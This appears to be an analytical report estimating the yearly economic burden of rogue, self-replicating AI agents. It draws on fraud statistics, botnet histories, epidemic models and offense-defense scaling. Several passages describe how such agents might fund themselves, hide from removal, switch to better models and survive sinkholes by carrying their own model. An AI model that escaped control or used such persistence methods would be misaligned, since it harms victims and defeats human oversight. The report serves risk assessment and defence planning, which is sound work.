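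Losses from redirected business payments fell relative to online sales. Part of the difference may be that these payments often go through banks, which can freeze them if the victim acts quickly. In 2020 an FBI team got banks to freeze $380 million of the $463 million in the cases it handled, according to the FBI's *2020 Internet Crime Report*.

British data show a similar contrast. Losses from authorised payment fraud rose 37%, from £421 million in 2020, the first year with comparable figures, to £576 million in 2025, while consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter. Investment scams reached a record £222 million, but scams that redirect a genuine payment fell from more than half of authorised losses to less than a quarter. UK Finance suggests that banks can catch redirected payments by checking whether the payee's name matches the account. This check does not help when the victim trusts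 the payee. As in the 2026 figures, some of the losses come from older scams. Frontier Economics estimates that refund rules reduced authorised fraud, but its estimate covers a narrower set of payments.

Unauthorised losses fell over the same five years, so total British payment fraud rose by only 6%, well below inflation. In Ireland, by contrast, the value of payment fraud rose by 27% in 2025 alone, although the number of fraudulent payments hardly changed, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026).

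The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which uses a large random sample, estimated about 3.4 million frauds in the year to March 2017, 3.2 million in the year to March 2024 and 4.2 million a year later. The increase of about a quarter over eight years is probably smaller than the growth in online spending. But the survey counts incidents rather than money lost, many of the frauds happened offline, and interviewers switched to telephone calls during the pandemic.

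### Jardine's case that the internet was getting safer

The best-known argument for using ratios comes from Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, a paper for a commission on internet governance. Jardine compares a town of 1,000 people that has 100 violent crimes a year with a city of 100,000 that has 1,000. The city has ten times as many crimes, but each resident is one-tenth as likely to be a victim. He argued that security companies were reporting only the total number of cybercrimes, not the rate.

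Jardine applied this reasoning to data from 2008 to 2014. The number of computers in botnets fell by 80%, and the number per internet user fell by 89%. Recorded attacks from websites grew about 60-fold, but only 32-fold per user, and the rate per user had been falling since 2012. In more than 30 comparisons, the ratio always gave a more favorable picture than the raw total.

Dividing by anything that is growing makes a trend look better, so that result was inevitable. Jardine was right that raw totals exaggerate the danger, but a 32-fold increase per user is hardly evidence of safety. The Register's *Cyber-security's dirty little secret* (2015) also noted that he had "relatively poor data", much of it from security companies.

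A more serious problem with Jardine's cost figures is that he divided the average cost of a data breach by the size of the internet economy, which leaves out the number of breaches. Suppose the average cost stays the same while breaches triple and the internet economy grows by half. Jardine's measure would fall by a third, even though total losses had doubled relative to the internet economy.

Later data support Jardine's method more than his optimism. His argument holds for card fraud, where losses grew more slowly than spending, but not for losses reported to the FBI, which rose more than fivefold relative to online sales. Reported losses per American rose even more, from about $3 in 2015 to about $60 in 2025. The number of internet users worldwide almost doubled during the years Jardine studied, but most Americans were already online by 2015, so growth in users could no longer offset growth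 in losses.

### What brought some crimes under control

Criminals used to copy the magnetic stripe on a bank card and make a working duplicate. A chip creates a new code for each payment, so a copied code can't be reused. British losses from counterfeit cards fell from £37 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance traces the decline back to 2008 and attributes it to chips. Criminals can still use stolen card details online, and this fraud caused 71% of British card losses in 2025.

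Banks responded with one-time passcodes and fraud scoring, which uses software to estimate each payment's risk of fraud and block the riskiest. Criminals now trick customers into revealing the codes, but the average loss from a fraudulent online or telephone purchase fell from £300 to £132. By the banks' count, attempted card fraud fell from about 22p to 18p per £100 spent between 2016 and 2025, and the share that succeeded fell from 39% to 31%. Better blocking therefore reduced losses per £100 spent slightly more than the fall in attempted fraud did.

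Spam filters did the same for junk email. Automatic updates repaired flaws without waiting for the owner, which made it harder for ordinary worms to spread. Updates probably contributed to the fall in botnets that Jardine reported, although researchers also changed how they counted infected machines.

In each case, a few companies could protect millions of people by changing a card, an email service or an operating system. Investment scams have no equivalent fix. Victims often ignore warnings because they trust the payee, and their first payments may be too small to look unusual.

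These defences have cost a great deal, though nobody publishes a complete total. In 2012 Anderson and colleagues put the defence of card payments at $2.4 billion a year worldwide. Card fees give a rough idea of the possible cost now. According to the Nilson Report, American merchants paid $172 billion in processing fees on $11.2 trillion of purchases in 2023, or $1.53 per $100. Most of that pays for other things, such as customer rewards and banks' profits. But if 5% went on preventing fraud, the cost would be $8.6 billion, compared with $14.3 billion of fraud losses on American cards. The total burden can therefore rise while the loss ratio falls, if defence costs grow faster than losses fall.

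Automatic updates cost little per device, but one mistake can affect many devices at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

### What the figures show about AI since 2023

Losses reported to the FBI grew at a slower rate after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. This is evidence against a sudden AI-driven explosion of fraud, but AI may still have added to losses, since the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom probably raised the earlier growth rates. If losses would otherwise have grown by only 15% a year after 2022, they would have reached about $15.7 billion in 2025, and AI might explain the other $5.2 billion reported that year. But losses might have grown just as fast without AI,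 and there is no way to tell from the totals alone.

The FBI's count of AI-related complaints doesn't settle the matter either. It misses AI that victims don't notice, and it could include a fake AI investment fund run entirely by people, because the label applies to any complaint that mentions AI. Subtracting the losses from all these complaints would lower the growth in 2025 from 26% to 20%.

AI also helps defenders, which may be one reason card fraud rates kept falling. *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI*, in the Nilson Report newsletter, credits AI with helping to reduce those rates and predicts another fall in the 2025 figures. In Britain, BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine financial institutions in 2025, while confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose by only 7% nationally. The two figures cover different groups of customers,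 but they suggest that most of the extra attempts failed.

If cheap AI conversation were already making small thefts worthwhile, the average loss should fall as the number of victims rises. The average loss per complaint to the FBI instead rose from about $14,000 in 2023 to $20,700 in 2025, though the FBI's data could miss many small thefts. Small thefts have become much more common in British card fraud, but UK Finance links these to stolen passcodes and tighter bank checks. The FBI's yearly figures end in 2025, when criminals mostly used AI to assist human scammers, so the figures offer little evidence about agents that run scams by themselves.

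## An estimate of the yearly burden and whether it is tolerable

No crime statistics yet cover agents that run scams by themselves, so any estimate of what a rogue AI population would cost society has to rest on assumptions. This one is illustrative, not a forecast. It starts from the agents' yearly running cost, because an agent that pays for its own computing power must earn at least what it spends. Multiplying that minimum income by the estimated cost to society of each dollar an agent earns gives a rough yearly total.

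### The least that the agents would have to earn

Suppose an agent costs $1 an hour to run, the price of a third of an H100 chip rented at $3 an hour. It then has to earn $8,760 a year. The table multiplies this amount by the number of agents and by cost multipliers of 1, 10 and 100.

| Agents | Minimum income | Cost to society, multiplier 1 | Multiplier 10 | Multiplier 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
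| 10,000 | $88 million | $88 million | $876 million | $8.8 billion |
| 100,000 | $876 million | $876 million | $8.8 billion | $88 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion | $88 billion | $876 billion |

The multipliers come from existing crimes. A scam victim loses roughly what the scammer gains, so agents that earned all their income from scams would have a multiplier near 1, before counting victims' time and the cost of defences. Anderson and colleagues put the indirect and defence costs of new cybercrimes at ten times the criminals' earnings or more. Rao and Reiley's ratio for spam is about 100. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a comment on their work, puts the spammers' gains at around $300 million instead of $200 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67. Sysdig's figure of $53 lost for every dollar of cryptocurrency mined also lies between 10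 and 100.

Agents could earn more than the minimum. If they spent the surplus on making more copies, more agents would compete for the same victims and receiving accounts, and income per agent would fall towards the running cost. If they saved the surplus, they would steal more than the amount used in the table.

The larger populations might have trouble earning even the minimum. The 100,000 agents in the middle row would need slightly more than the $820 million in ransomware payments that Chainalysis traced for 2025. A million agents would need more than ten times that amount, and difficulty cashing out could stop them from getting it.

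### Correcting the simple multiplication

Agents on stolen machines need no income, but the owners lose the computing power and pay for the clean-up. At $10,000 per clean-up, the multiplier (the owners' total loss divided by the value of the stolen computing power) would be 1.2 if each hijacked account supplied $50,000 of computing power before its owner noticed, and 3 if it supplied only $5,000.

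Some agents might also earn money honestly. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) suggests freelance writing, software development and rewards for reporting security flaws. One $20,000 reward would cover an agent's running costs for more than two years. Customers who got useful work for their money would lose nothing. But agents that reported many invented flaws for each real one would burden software maintainers, as such reports burdened curl's maintainers.

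Part of the agents' crime would replace crime that people would otherwise have committed. If half of it did, the added cost would be half the total in the table.

The largest correction is for defence, because the world already pays for much of it. Clayton (2020) summarises the 2012 findings as about 10 cents per person for new cybercrimes and about $100 per person for defence, but defence spending would not rise by another $100 if crime rose by another 10 cents.

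With 100,000 agents and a multiplier of 10 (1 for direct losses and 9 for indirect and defence costs), the added burden is about $8.8 billion a year. If the world already pays two thirds of the 9, the multiplier for the added crime falls to 4. If half of that crime also replaces human crime, the multiplier falls to 2 and the added burden to about $1.8 billion a year.

Other costs push the estimate back up, because the simple multiplication does not separately count losses such as a closed wiki or an honest seller who gives up. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) leave lost trust and psychological harm out of their estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a study published by the AI policy research group GovAI, and think such unmeasured costs may well exceed the direct ones.

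Defenders might also react to the agents' reputation more than to their thefts. Lukosiute and colleagues put worldwide spending on cybersecurity at about $200 billion a year. A 5% increase driven by fear of rogue agents would add $10 billion, more than five times the corrected estimate. Extra checks on website visitors could cost another few billion dollars in people's time.

### Which assumption matters most

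The next table changes one assumption at a time from a baseline of 100,000 agents, $1 an hour and a multiplier of 10, which gives $8.8 billion a year.

| Assumption | Range | Yearly burden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 10,000 to 1,000,000 | $0.9–88 billion |
| Cost multiplier | 1 to 100 | $0.9–88 billion |
| Running cost per hour | $0.10 to $3 | $0.9–26 billion |
| Share of indirect and defence costs already paid | two thirds to none | $3.5–8.8 billion |
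| Share of crime that replaces human crime | half to none | $4.4–8.8 billion |

The number of agents and the multiplier have equal effects on the estimate only because both ranges span a factor of 100. Existing crimes provide some evidence for the multiplier's range, but there is almost no evidence for the number of agents, which could be zero or several million. The number of agents is therefore the assumption most likely to make the estimate badly wrong.

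The number of agents is also a poor measure of the burden without their running cost. The 133,000 model copies that two million household devices could support would use computing power worth about $1 million a year, or $8 per copy. By this method, even if they cost society 100 times the value of that computing power, the total would be only $100 million a year. The method could understate their harm, because a slow agent that runs for $8 a year can still hold scam conversations worth much more than that.

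Amodei's warning of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage matches only the most extreme cell of the first table. Damage of $200 billion a year would take about 2.3 million agents with a multiplier of 10, or 230,000 with a multiplier of 100. The 2.3 million agents would have to earn or steal $20 billion a year, compared with the at least $14 billion that cryptocurrency scams took in 2025. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario about escaped AIs, guessed that the population could reach a few million at most, because the model in the scenario was too large to run on more machines. That would be enough, but the guess was about a fictional model with roughly human ability at many tasks.

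Amodei also did not say the damage would recur every year. A few days of worldwide disruption could cost that much even if the agents earned nothing. His figure is therefore more plausible as the cost of a single disaster than as a yearly running cost.

### Is the burden small relative to output?

A burden might be tolerable because it is small compared with world output. The best available comparison is existing cybercrime, which Lukosiute and colleagues estimate costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Of the $500 billion, individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses and public bodies lose or spend on recovery another $200 billion, and further defence spending accounts for $100 billion.

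The figure for businesses starts from a British government survey of 2,180 firms. Among firms that suffered harm, the worst incident of the year cost £8,260 on average. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents, and call the multiplier a subjective judgement. They then scale the result up to the British economy and the world.

The figure for individuals starts from a survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 a year to six kinds of cybercrime. The published calculation assumes that these six make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, but the study also gives a more recent share of 14%. Using 14% would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the total to about $740 billion, which is still within the interval. The estimate is therefore useful mainly for its order of magnitude.

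The table compares the estimated yearly burden with other burdens. It uses a world output of $100 trillion, which is slightly low, and a world population of 8.2 billion. The shop theft figure combines the National Retail Federation's estimate of $112 billion in missing stock with its finding that outsiders stole 36% of that stock. The influenza figure comes from a 2018 study by Putri and colleagues and includes medical care and lost work.

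| Burden | Yearly cost | Share of output | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 rogue agents, multiplier 10 | $8.8 billion | 0.009% | $1 |
| 1,000,000 rogue agents, multiplier 10 | $88 billion | 0.09% | $11 |
| 1,000,000 rogue agents, multiplier 100 | $876 billion | 0.9% | $107 |
| Existing cybercrime, worldwide | $500 billion | 0.5% | $61 |
| Card fraud, worldwide, 2024 | $33 billion | 0.03% | $4 |
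| Theft from shops by outsiders, United States, 2022 | $40 billion | 0.2% | $120 |
| Seasonal influenza, United States, 2015 prices | $11 billion | 0.06% | $35 |
| All crime, Canada, 2003 | C$70 billion | 6% | C$2,200 |

The Canadian total, which Anderson and colleagues cite, includes C$47 billion in costs to victims, C$13 billion for criminal justice and C$10 billion for defences. The shares of output are easier to compare than the amounts per person, because Americans and Canadians are much richer than the world average.

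By this test, 100,000 agents would be tolerable, since relative to output they would cost about a quarter as much as card fraud. A million agents with a multiplier of 10 would be a more noticeable burden, somewhat above the cost of influenza in the United States, and with a multiplier of 100 they would cost more than all existing cybercrime. But people have not necessarily consented to the burdens they put up with, and this one would add to them.

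A small burden could also go unnoticed. An extra $8.8 billion is less than 2% of existing cybercrime losses, and estimates of that total are uncertain by a factor of ten. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect a gradual AI-driven increase directly from such totals. They also note that AI companies' safety policies mostly focus on single large events. California's frontier AI law uses a threshold of $1 billion in damage, and a rogue AI population could cause about nine times that much each year through incidents that each fall far below the threshold.

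### Is living with it cheaper than eradicating it?

A burden can be small and still not worth accepting if it would be cheap to remove. The value of trying to eradicate the agents depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and how long they would stay away:

value of an attempt = chance of success × yearly burden × years until agents return

If the burden is $8.8 billion a year, an eradication attempt with a 25% chance of working is worth $4.4 billion if somebody releases new agents two years later. An attempt that was certain to work and kept the agents away for 20 years would be worth about $175 billion, without discounting future benefits. Open-weight models make two years the more realistic assumption, because anyone who still has the files can release new agents.

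Anderson and colleagues give figures for what removal might cost. A German centre spent about €2 million in its first year, or about €6 for each of the 315,518 people it notified of an infected computer. Most ran an automatic cleaning tool, and fewer than 1% needed help by telephone. At that price, notifying the owners of two million devices would cost about €13 million. But the slow decline of Conficker suggests that such centres don't achieve much, and there may be no cleaning tool for TV boxes.

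Thorough cleaning costs far more. The same paper's cautious estimate for Britain was $500 million a year for about 1.1 million infected households, or roughly $450 each. At that rate, cleaning two million devices would cost $900 million. If agents earned $24 million a year from those devices through advertising fraud, and the multiplier were 10, the burden would be $240 million a year and the clean-up would take almost four years to pay for itself. The devices could be infected again before then. Criminals at the time paid about $50 on average per thousand infected computers, so replacing two million would have cost them $100,000.

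Eradication therefore looks like a poor investment if the agents are spread across household devices and can easily return. It looks better if most of them depend on a limited number of data-centre machines, or if defenders already remove copies almost as fast as they appear and a little more effort would make the population die out. In either case, closing accounts and repairing the worst flaws can be worthwhile even if some agents survive.

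### Is the burden fairly distributed?

An average of $1 per person does not show how the losses are distributed. If 100,000 agents stole their $876 million in thefts of $200, about 4.4 million people would each lose a sum that most could recover from. The same total, stolen in thefts of $60,000, would take the savings of about 14,600 people.

Existing losses are closer to the second pattern. FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026) gives 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $11.4 billion, or about $63,000 per complaint. According to CyberScoop, people aged 60 and over filed about 201,000 complaints of all kinds and lost nearly $7.75 billion, 37% of all reported losses. Their average loss was about $39,000 per complaint, almost twice the average for all ages.

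Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, taking $60,000 from somebody who has $80,000 does almost twice as much harm as taking $1 from each of 60,000 people with the same wealth. Taking $79,000 from that person does more than four times as much harm as taking $1 from each of 79,000 people. Concentrating losses on a few people would therefore make the burden several times worse than its dollar total suggests, even before counting distress.

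Card fraud is easier to tolerate because banks spread the losses. Americans reported $282 million of card and cheque fraud in 2025 to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, while the Nilson Report's figures imply about $14 billion of fraud on American cards in 2024. Most cardholders get their money back, so they have little reason to complain to the FBI. A rogue AI population could pass the fairness test in countries with refund rules like America's if it mainly copied card numbers, but it would fail almost everywhere if it persuaded pensioners to transfer their savings.

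Defences are also uneven. Lukosiute and colleagues note that large companies and rich countries do most of the world's security spending. If AI protected them better and pushed rogue agents towards small firms, clinics and poorer countries, the total burden could fall but be shared less fairly.

### Endemic malware and the risk of a rare disaster

The case for living with the agents is that people already live with botnets and spam. They have not eliminated either, but filters, refunds and updates keep the harm low enough for most people to ignore. Trying to remove every copy might require checking identities on every website and monitoring every rented computer, which could cost more than the agents do.

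Anderson and colleagues use terrorism to illustrate the danger of overreaction. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost no more than $500,000 to carry out, and by 2008 one estimate put American spending on defence and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq at over $3 trillion. The comparison is extreme, since the attacks killed thousands of people and the wars had other causes. But thefts by an AI that nobody controls would probably frighten people more than the same thefts by a human gang, and governments might spend more in response.

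Spending less on antivirus software and more on catching criminals, as Anderson and colleagues prefer, would not work against ownerless agents, because there is "no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers," as Rohlf puts it. Living with the agents would therefore require continued spending on security, and the comparison with spam holds only if somebody keeps paying for the filters.

The case against tolerating a rogue population is strongest for harm that money cannot repair. Doyle and Moschetta (2026) write in *Tracking the unseen* that cybercriminals used to avoid causing deaths because they did not want police attention, but disrupting key services, including hospitals, has become common. An agent might avoid hospitals if it could foresee that an attack would intensify the hunt for its copies, but a careless agent could shut down a hospital without recognising it as one.

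Rare disasters could also cost more than all the ordinary crime. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a high estimate of $10 billion in damage from WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread worldwide in 2017. A 10% chance of a similar event each year would add an average of $1 billion to the yearly burden. A 3% yearly chance of $300 billion in damage, which is in the range of Amodei's warning, would add $9 billion and double the estimate for 100,000 agents. These risks are a reason to spend on limiting the worst losses, for example through backup systems for hospitals and delays on unusually large transfers, before trying to remove the last few thousand copies.

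## Whether the burden would level off or compound

A burden of $8.8 billion a year is easier to accept if it stays at that level. It might not, because the agents and the people removing them would both keep changing their methods.

The yearly burden is the number of agents multiplied by what each one costs society. In the epidemic model, the number of agents depends on how fast an infected device infects others (b), how fast owners clean their devices (c) and how many devices are vulnerable (N). People who might fall for a scam are a second vulnerable pool. A feedback loop arises when growth in the agent population changes one of these quantities in a way that speeds up or slows further growth.

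### Loops that would raise the burden

An agent that earns more than its running cost can rent more computing power and start another copy. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) reports that the GreedyRat botnet may earn its operators about $70,000 a month by renting out victims' TV boxes and internet connections. That would pay for 32 H100s running around the clock at $3 an hour each. GreedyRat had more than 450,000 active devices on just one of its accounts, so this estimate amounts to at most about 16 cents per device per month. Growth funded this way slows as the population gets larger, because more copies compete for the same customers, victims and receiving accounts.

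Agents could also improve without earning anything, by downloading better open-weight models as they came out. Air and colleagues mention switching models as one way for agents to get by on cheaper hardware. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, breaks down the success rate of the worm that Guan and colleagues built. It found a flaw about 80% of the time, exploited the flaw 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, so about 37% of full attacks succeeded. If a newer model raised the exploitation rate to 80%, about 56% of full attacks would succeed and the worm would spread about one and a half times as fast. In the earlier example with a five-day doubling time, owners would have to clean devices in under four days on average, instead of 5.8, to make the population die out. This improvement would come from outside the population, whose size doesn't affect how fast models improve, and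 defenders get the same models.

Removal selects for the agents that are hardest to remove. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and 10 of them hide well. Each month, owners remove 90% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones. After three months, about one of each kind remains, so hidden copies have gone from 1% of the population to about half. If they pass on their methods, the next wave will be harder to remove. But hiding also limits how much an agent can do, as it did for the mining programs that ran only when the computer was idle. Selection could therefore produce agents that last longer but do less harm per year.

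Defenders can also fall permanently behind. If a team can fix 100 flaws a month and 180 arrive, its backlog grows by 80 a month and after a year amounts to almost ten months' work. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In one week in November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, and hurried patches may have caused them. Outages caused by hurried patches give other companies a reason to patch more slowly.

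Finally, arresting programmers could not stop the agents' development, because the agents could improve themselves. Arrests often come too late even when a person is responsible. In May 2026 Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of building and running the Kimwolf botnet, Krebs on Security reports. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that a new version of Kimwolf had been running since February, before police seized the botnet's servers in March. The new version looks up its instructions on Ethereum, a public blockchain that no police force can seize.

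### Loops that would lower it

Malware competes for machines as well as for victims. Mirai, a worm that hijacked cameras and routers in 2016, shut down rival malware on the devices it infected. If rivals held 30% of the vulnerable devices and the agents could not dislodge them, the agents' long-run share in the epidemic model would fall by 30 percentage points, for example from 81% to 51%. Society would gain much less than this drop suggests, because the rivals also do damage. Some malware can also share a device. GreedyRat installs six to eight bandwidth-selling programs on each device, but two language models would have trouble fitting into the same small memory.

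Each wave of attacks also leads people to repair the flaws it used. Rohlf recalls that early internet worms could reach more than a tenth of all connected computers within hours. Worms had become rarer by the 2010s, partly because companies patched faster, made software harder to exploit and organised joint responses, and partly because attackers began to save valuable flaws for quieter uses.

This hardening helped only partly against the Kimwolf botnet, which abused residential proxy networks (services that route customers' traffic through other people's home connections) to reach devices inside home networks. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Kimwolf's spread slowed somewhat after the security firm Synthient published the flaw on 2 January. But SecurityWeek reports that another botnet, JackSkid, also grew through residential proxy networks. Hardening would work even less well against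 agents that can devise a new attack for each machine.

Automation also makes defence cheaper. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that companies used one of its models to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. Clark suggests that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. These agents could reach devices that their owners never check, but they would need legal permission to enter them and could break some by mistake.

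Replacing old devices helps mainly by shrinking the pool of vulnerable ones. If households replace a TV box every five years, replacement removes only about 0.05% of infected boxes a day, far too few to stop an agent that doubles every five days. But if a fifth of the vulnerable devices were replaced with secure ones each year, the pool would halve in about three years. This assumes the new devices are secure, and cheap ones often aren't.

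### Why more effort on both sides could help attackers first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that even when attackers and defenders both get better tools, the balance can shift first towards attackers and then towards defenders.

One of their models is a race to find flaws in software. Suppose the software has F flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, at random and independently of each other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

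usable flaws = A × (1 − D/F)

If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, they will have only about 10 in common, which leaves the attacker about 90 usable flaws. If each side finds 500, the attacker has about 250. But if each finds 900, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds, and only about 90 are usable. That number falls to zero once the defender has found every flaw.

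This result depends on the defender repairing every flaw it finds. In practice many repairs come late or never. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, by Sultan (2026), reports on a Verizon study of flaws that attackers were known to be using. If the defender repairs a share r of the flaws it finds, the formula becomes A × (1 − rD/F). The table sets r to 26% as an illustration, although some of the flaws Verizon counted may have been repaired later.

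| Flaws found by each side, out of 1,000 | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 97 |
| 500 | 250 | 435 |
| 900 | 90 | 689 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 740 |

If defenders don't repair every flaw they find, the shift in their favour can disappear. If they repair half or fewer, better tools on both sides never reduce the number of flaws attackers can use. The 2025 paper *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument to organisations that lag behind in security, which are the most likely to be stuck in this position.

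Garfinkel and Dafoe add two conditions that matter for AI. Defenders gain a lasting advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Defenders also do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because the attacker then knows of fewer that the defenders have missed. Attackers and defenders using similar AI models might well find similar flaws.

### What AI-driven discovery has changed so far

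The search for software flaws has sped up greatly. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let software makers use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

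Repairs to free software, which often depend on volunteers, have been much slower. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. That count was early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

But the gap had widened by November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public list had grown to 37,966 finds, of which 217 were marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and takes a harsh view of the project. The list also seems to undercount repairs, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic. Even twice as many repairs would be a tiny share of the finds. Some finds are also doubtful.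 Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports about it, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

The list also gives a rough estimate of how far defenders have moved along Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. If finds are independent, the share of Anthropic's finds that other people have also made equals the share of all flaws that those people have found. About 1,650 of Anthropic's finds were marked as duplicates, which is 4% of the total, or just under a quarter if Anthropic looked for duplicates only among the 7,349 finds it had made public. Both figures are well below one half, the point at which more effort by both sides starts to favour defenders. True coverage may be lower still, because people using similar tools would find many of the same flaws. This suggests that free software is still at the stage where better tools on both sides help attackers.

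Attackers have so far made limited use of this opportunity. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that monthly disclosures of security flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year. Still, they used 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by two thirds. Most of the increase seems to have come from flaws that were already public, and Google suggests attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working attacks.

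The security company Rapid7 found that attackers started using serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A company that installs patches every two weeks leaves a new flaw open for a week on average. Yet only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described AI as having a working role, and people still chose the targets.

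Rohlf predicted in 2024 that AI would help defenders a great deal and attackers only marginally. This fits companies that repair their own code, but not volunteers with thousands of unread reports. Rogue agents might also exploit more than the small share of flaws that attackers use now, because they could attack with little effort and would have less reason to be selective. A rise in that share, for example from one in 431 to one in 50, would be an early sign of less selective attacks.

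### Devices that nobody patches

Better repairs do not help a device that never receives them, such as a cheap TV box whose maker provides no updates. A maker can also be the source of the infection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong deliberately developed and ran a botnet on its own products. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that more than 1.3 million Videostrong boxes were sold with the malware already installed. GreedyRat got onto some boxes through a maker's own update.

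For these devices, an update can increase either c or the number of infections, depending on the maker. Replacing an infected device is no more dependable. *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (Krebs, 2025) reports that large American retailers have sold boxes for about $400 that relay strangers' traffic, and replacing an infected box with one of these does not reduce N.

Other neglected devices are harder to throw away. Krebs mentions healthcare equipment among the systems the XCPE operation probably affected. Forgotten model servers are another example. Markovic reports 212 flaws disclosed in 2026 in Ollama and similar programs. Updates can fix most of them, but only if somebody installs them.

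The pool of possible scam victims also refills, because new people open their first bank accounts every year and agents can change the story they tell.

### What happened to earlier botnets

The Mirai botnet shrank quickly, but the family of botnets built on its code has grown slowly since. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, peaked at about 600,000 in November 2016, and fell to around 100,000 by the end of the following February. But Mirai's creators had published the code, and other people kept building on it. Aisuru, a descendant that appeared in late 2024, was used to start Kimwolf in October 2025, and Kimwolf grew to more than two million devices. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes another descendant, reported in August 2026.

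Peak botnet size rose from 600,000 devices to two million over nine years, or about 14% a year. This is a crude measure because it compares only two botnets, and the number of connected devices also grew quickly over that period. Even so, the Mirai family survived the arrest of Mirai's creators and the decline of the original botnet. An open-weight agent could leave descendants in the same way.

The reported size of the BADBOX malware family, which comes preinstalled on many cheap Android devices, grew much faster. The security company HUMAN counted about 74,000 infected devices in 2023, when it and its partners disrupted the operation. In March 2025 it reported a successor, BADBOX 2.0, on more than a million devices, and that July Google put the number at over 10 million. Part of this increase must come from wider searches, since the counts used different methods. This makes them a poor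 measure of the growth rate, though they are still good evidence that the first disruption did not end the business.

Emotet, a botnet that spread through malicious email, recovered only partly after a takedown. Police took it over in January 2021 and later used their control to delete it from infected computers, but it returned that November. The US government had counted 1.6 million infected computers over nine and a half months before the takedown. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, counted about 130,000 in the first four months after the return. The monthly rate was very roughly a fifth of what it had been. SecurityWeek reported that SystemBC, another botnet, infected 10,000 devices after surviving a takedown.

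Some takedowns work even when there is no central server to seize. The computers in the Sality botnet passed commands directly to one another. According to the US Justice Department, the security company CrowdStrike and its partners disrupted the botnet with a sinkhole, which diverts the infected machines' messages to computers that defenders control. This works because ordinary bots need commands, but agents that carried their own model and made their own plans could keep working after losing contact with every other copy.

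### Three paths and how to tell them apart

The loops could combine into three long-run paths. In the table, each starts at $8.8 billion a year. The 20% annual decline is an assumption, while the 34% growth rate is the average annual growth in losses reported to the FBI between 2015 and 2025.

| Path | Condition | Burden after 5 years | Burden after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Owners clean devices faster than agents infect them, or the vulnerable pool shrinks | $2.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
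| Plateau | New infections balance removals, and both the pool and the cost per agent stay about the same | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Compounding | The number of agents or the cost of each one keeps growing faster than the other falls | $38 billion | $164 billion |

The burden could compound for years, but not indefinitely, because victims' savings and the supply of receiving accounts are limited. Judging by the precedents, the number of infected household devices is more likely to plateau or grow slowly than to decline steadily. Faster growth in the burden would probably have to come from better models, which could make each infected device more harmful even if the number of devices stayed the same.

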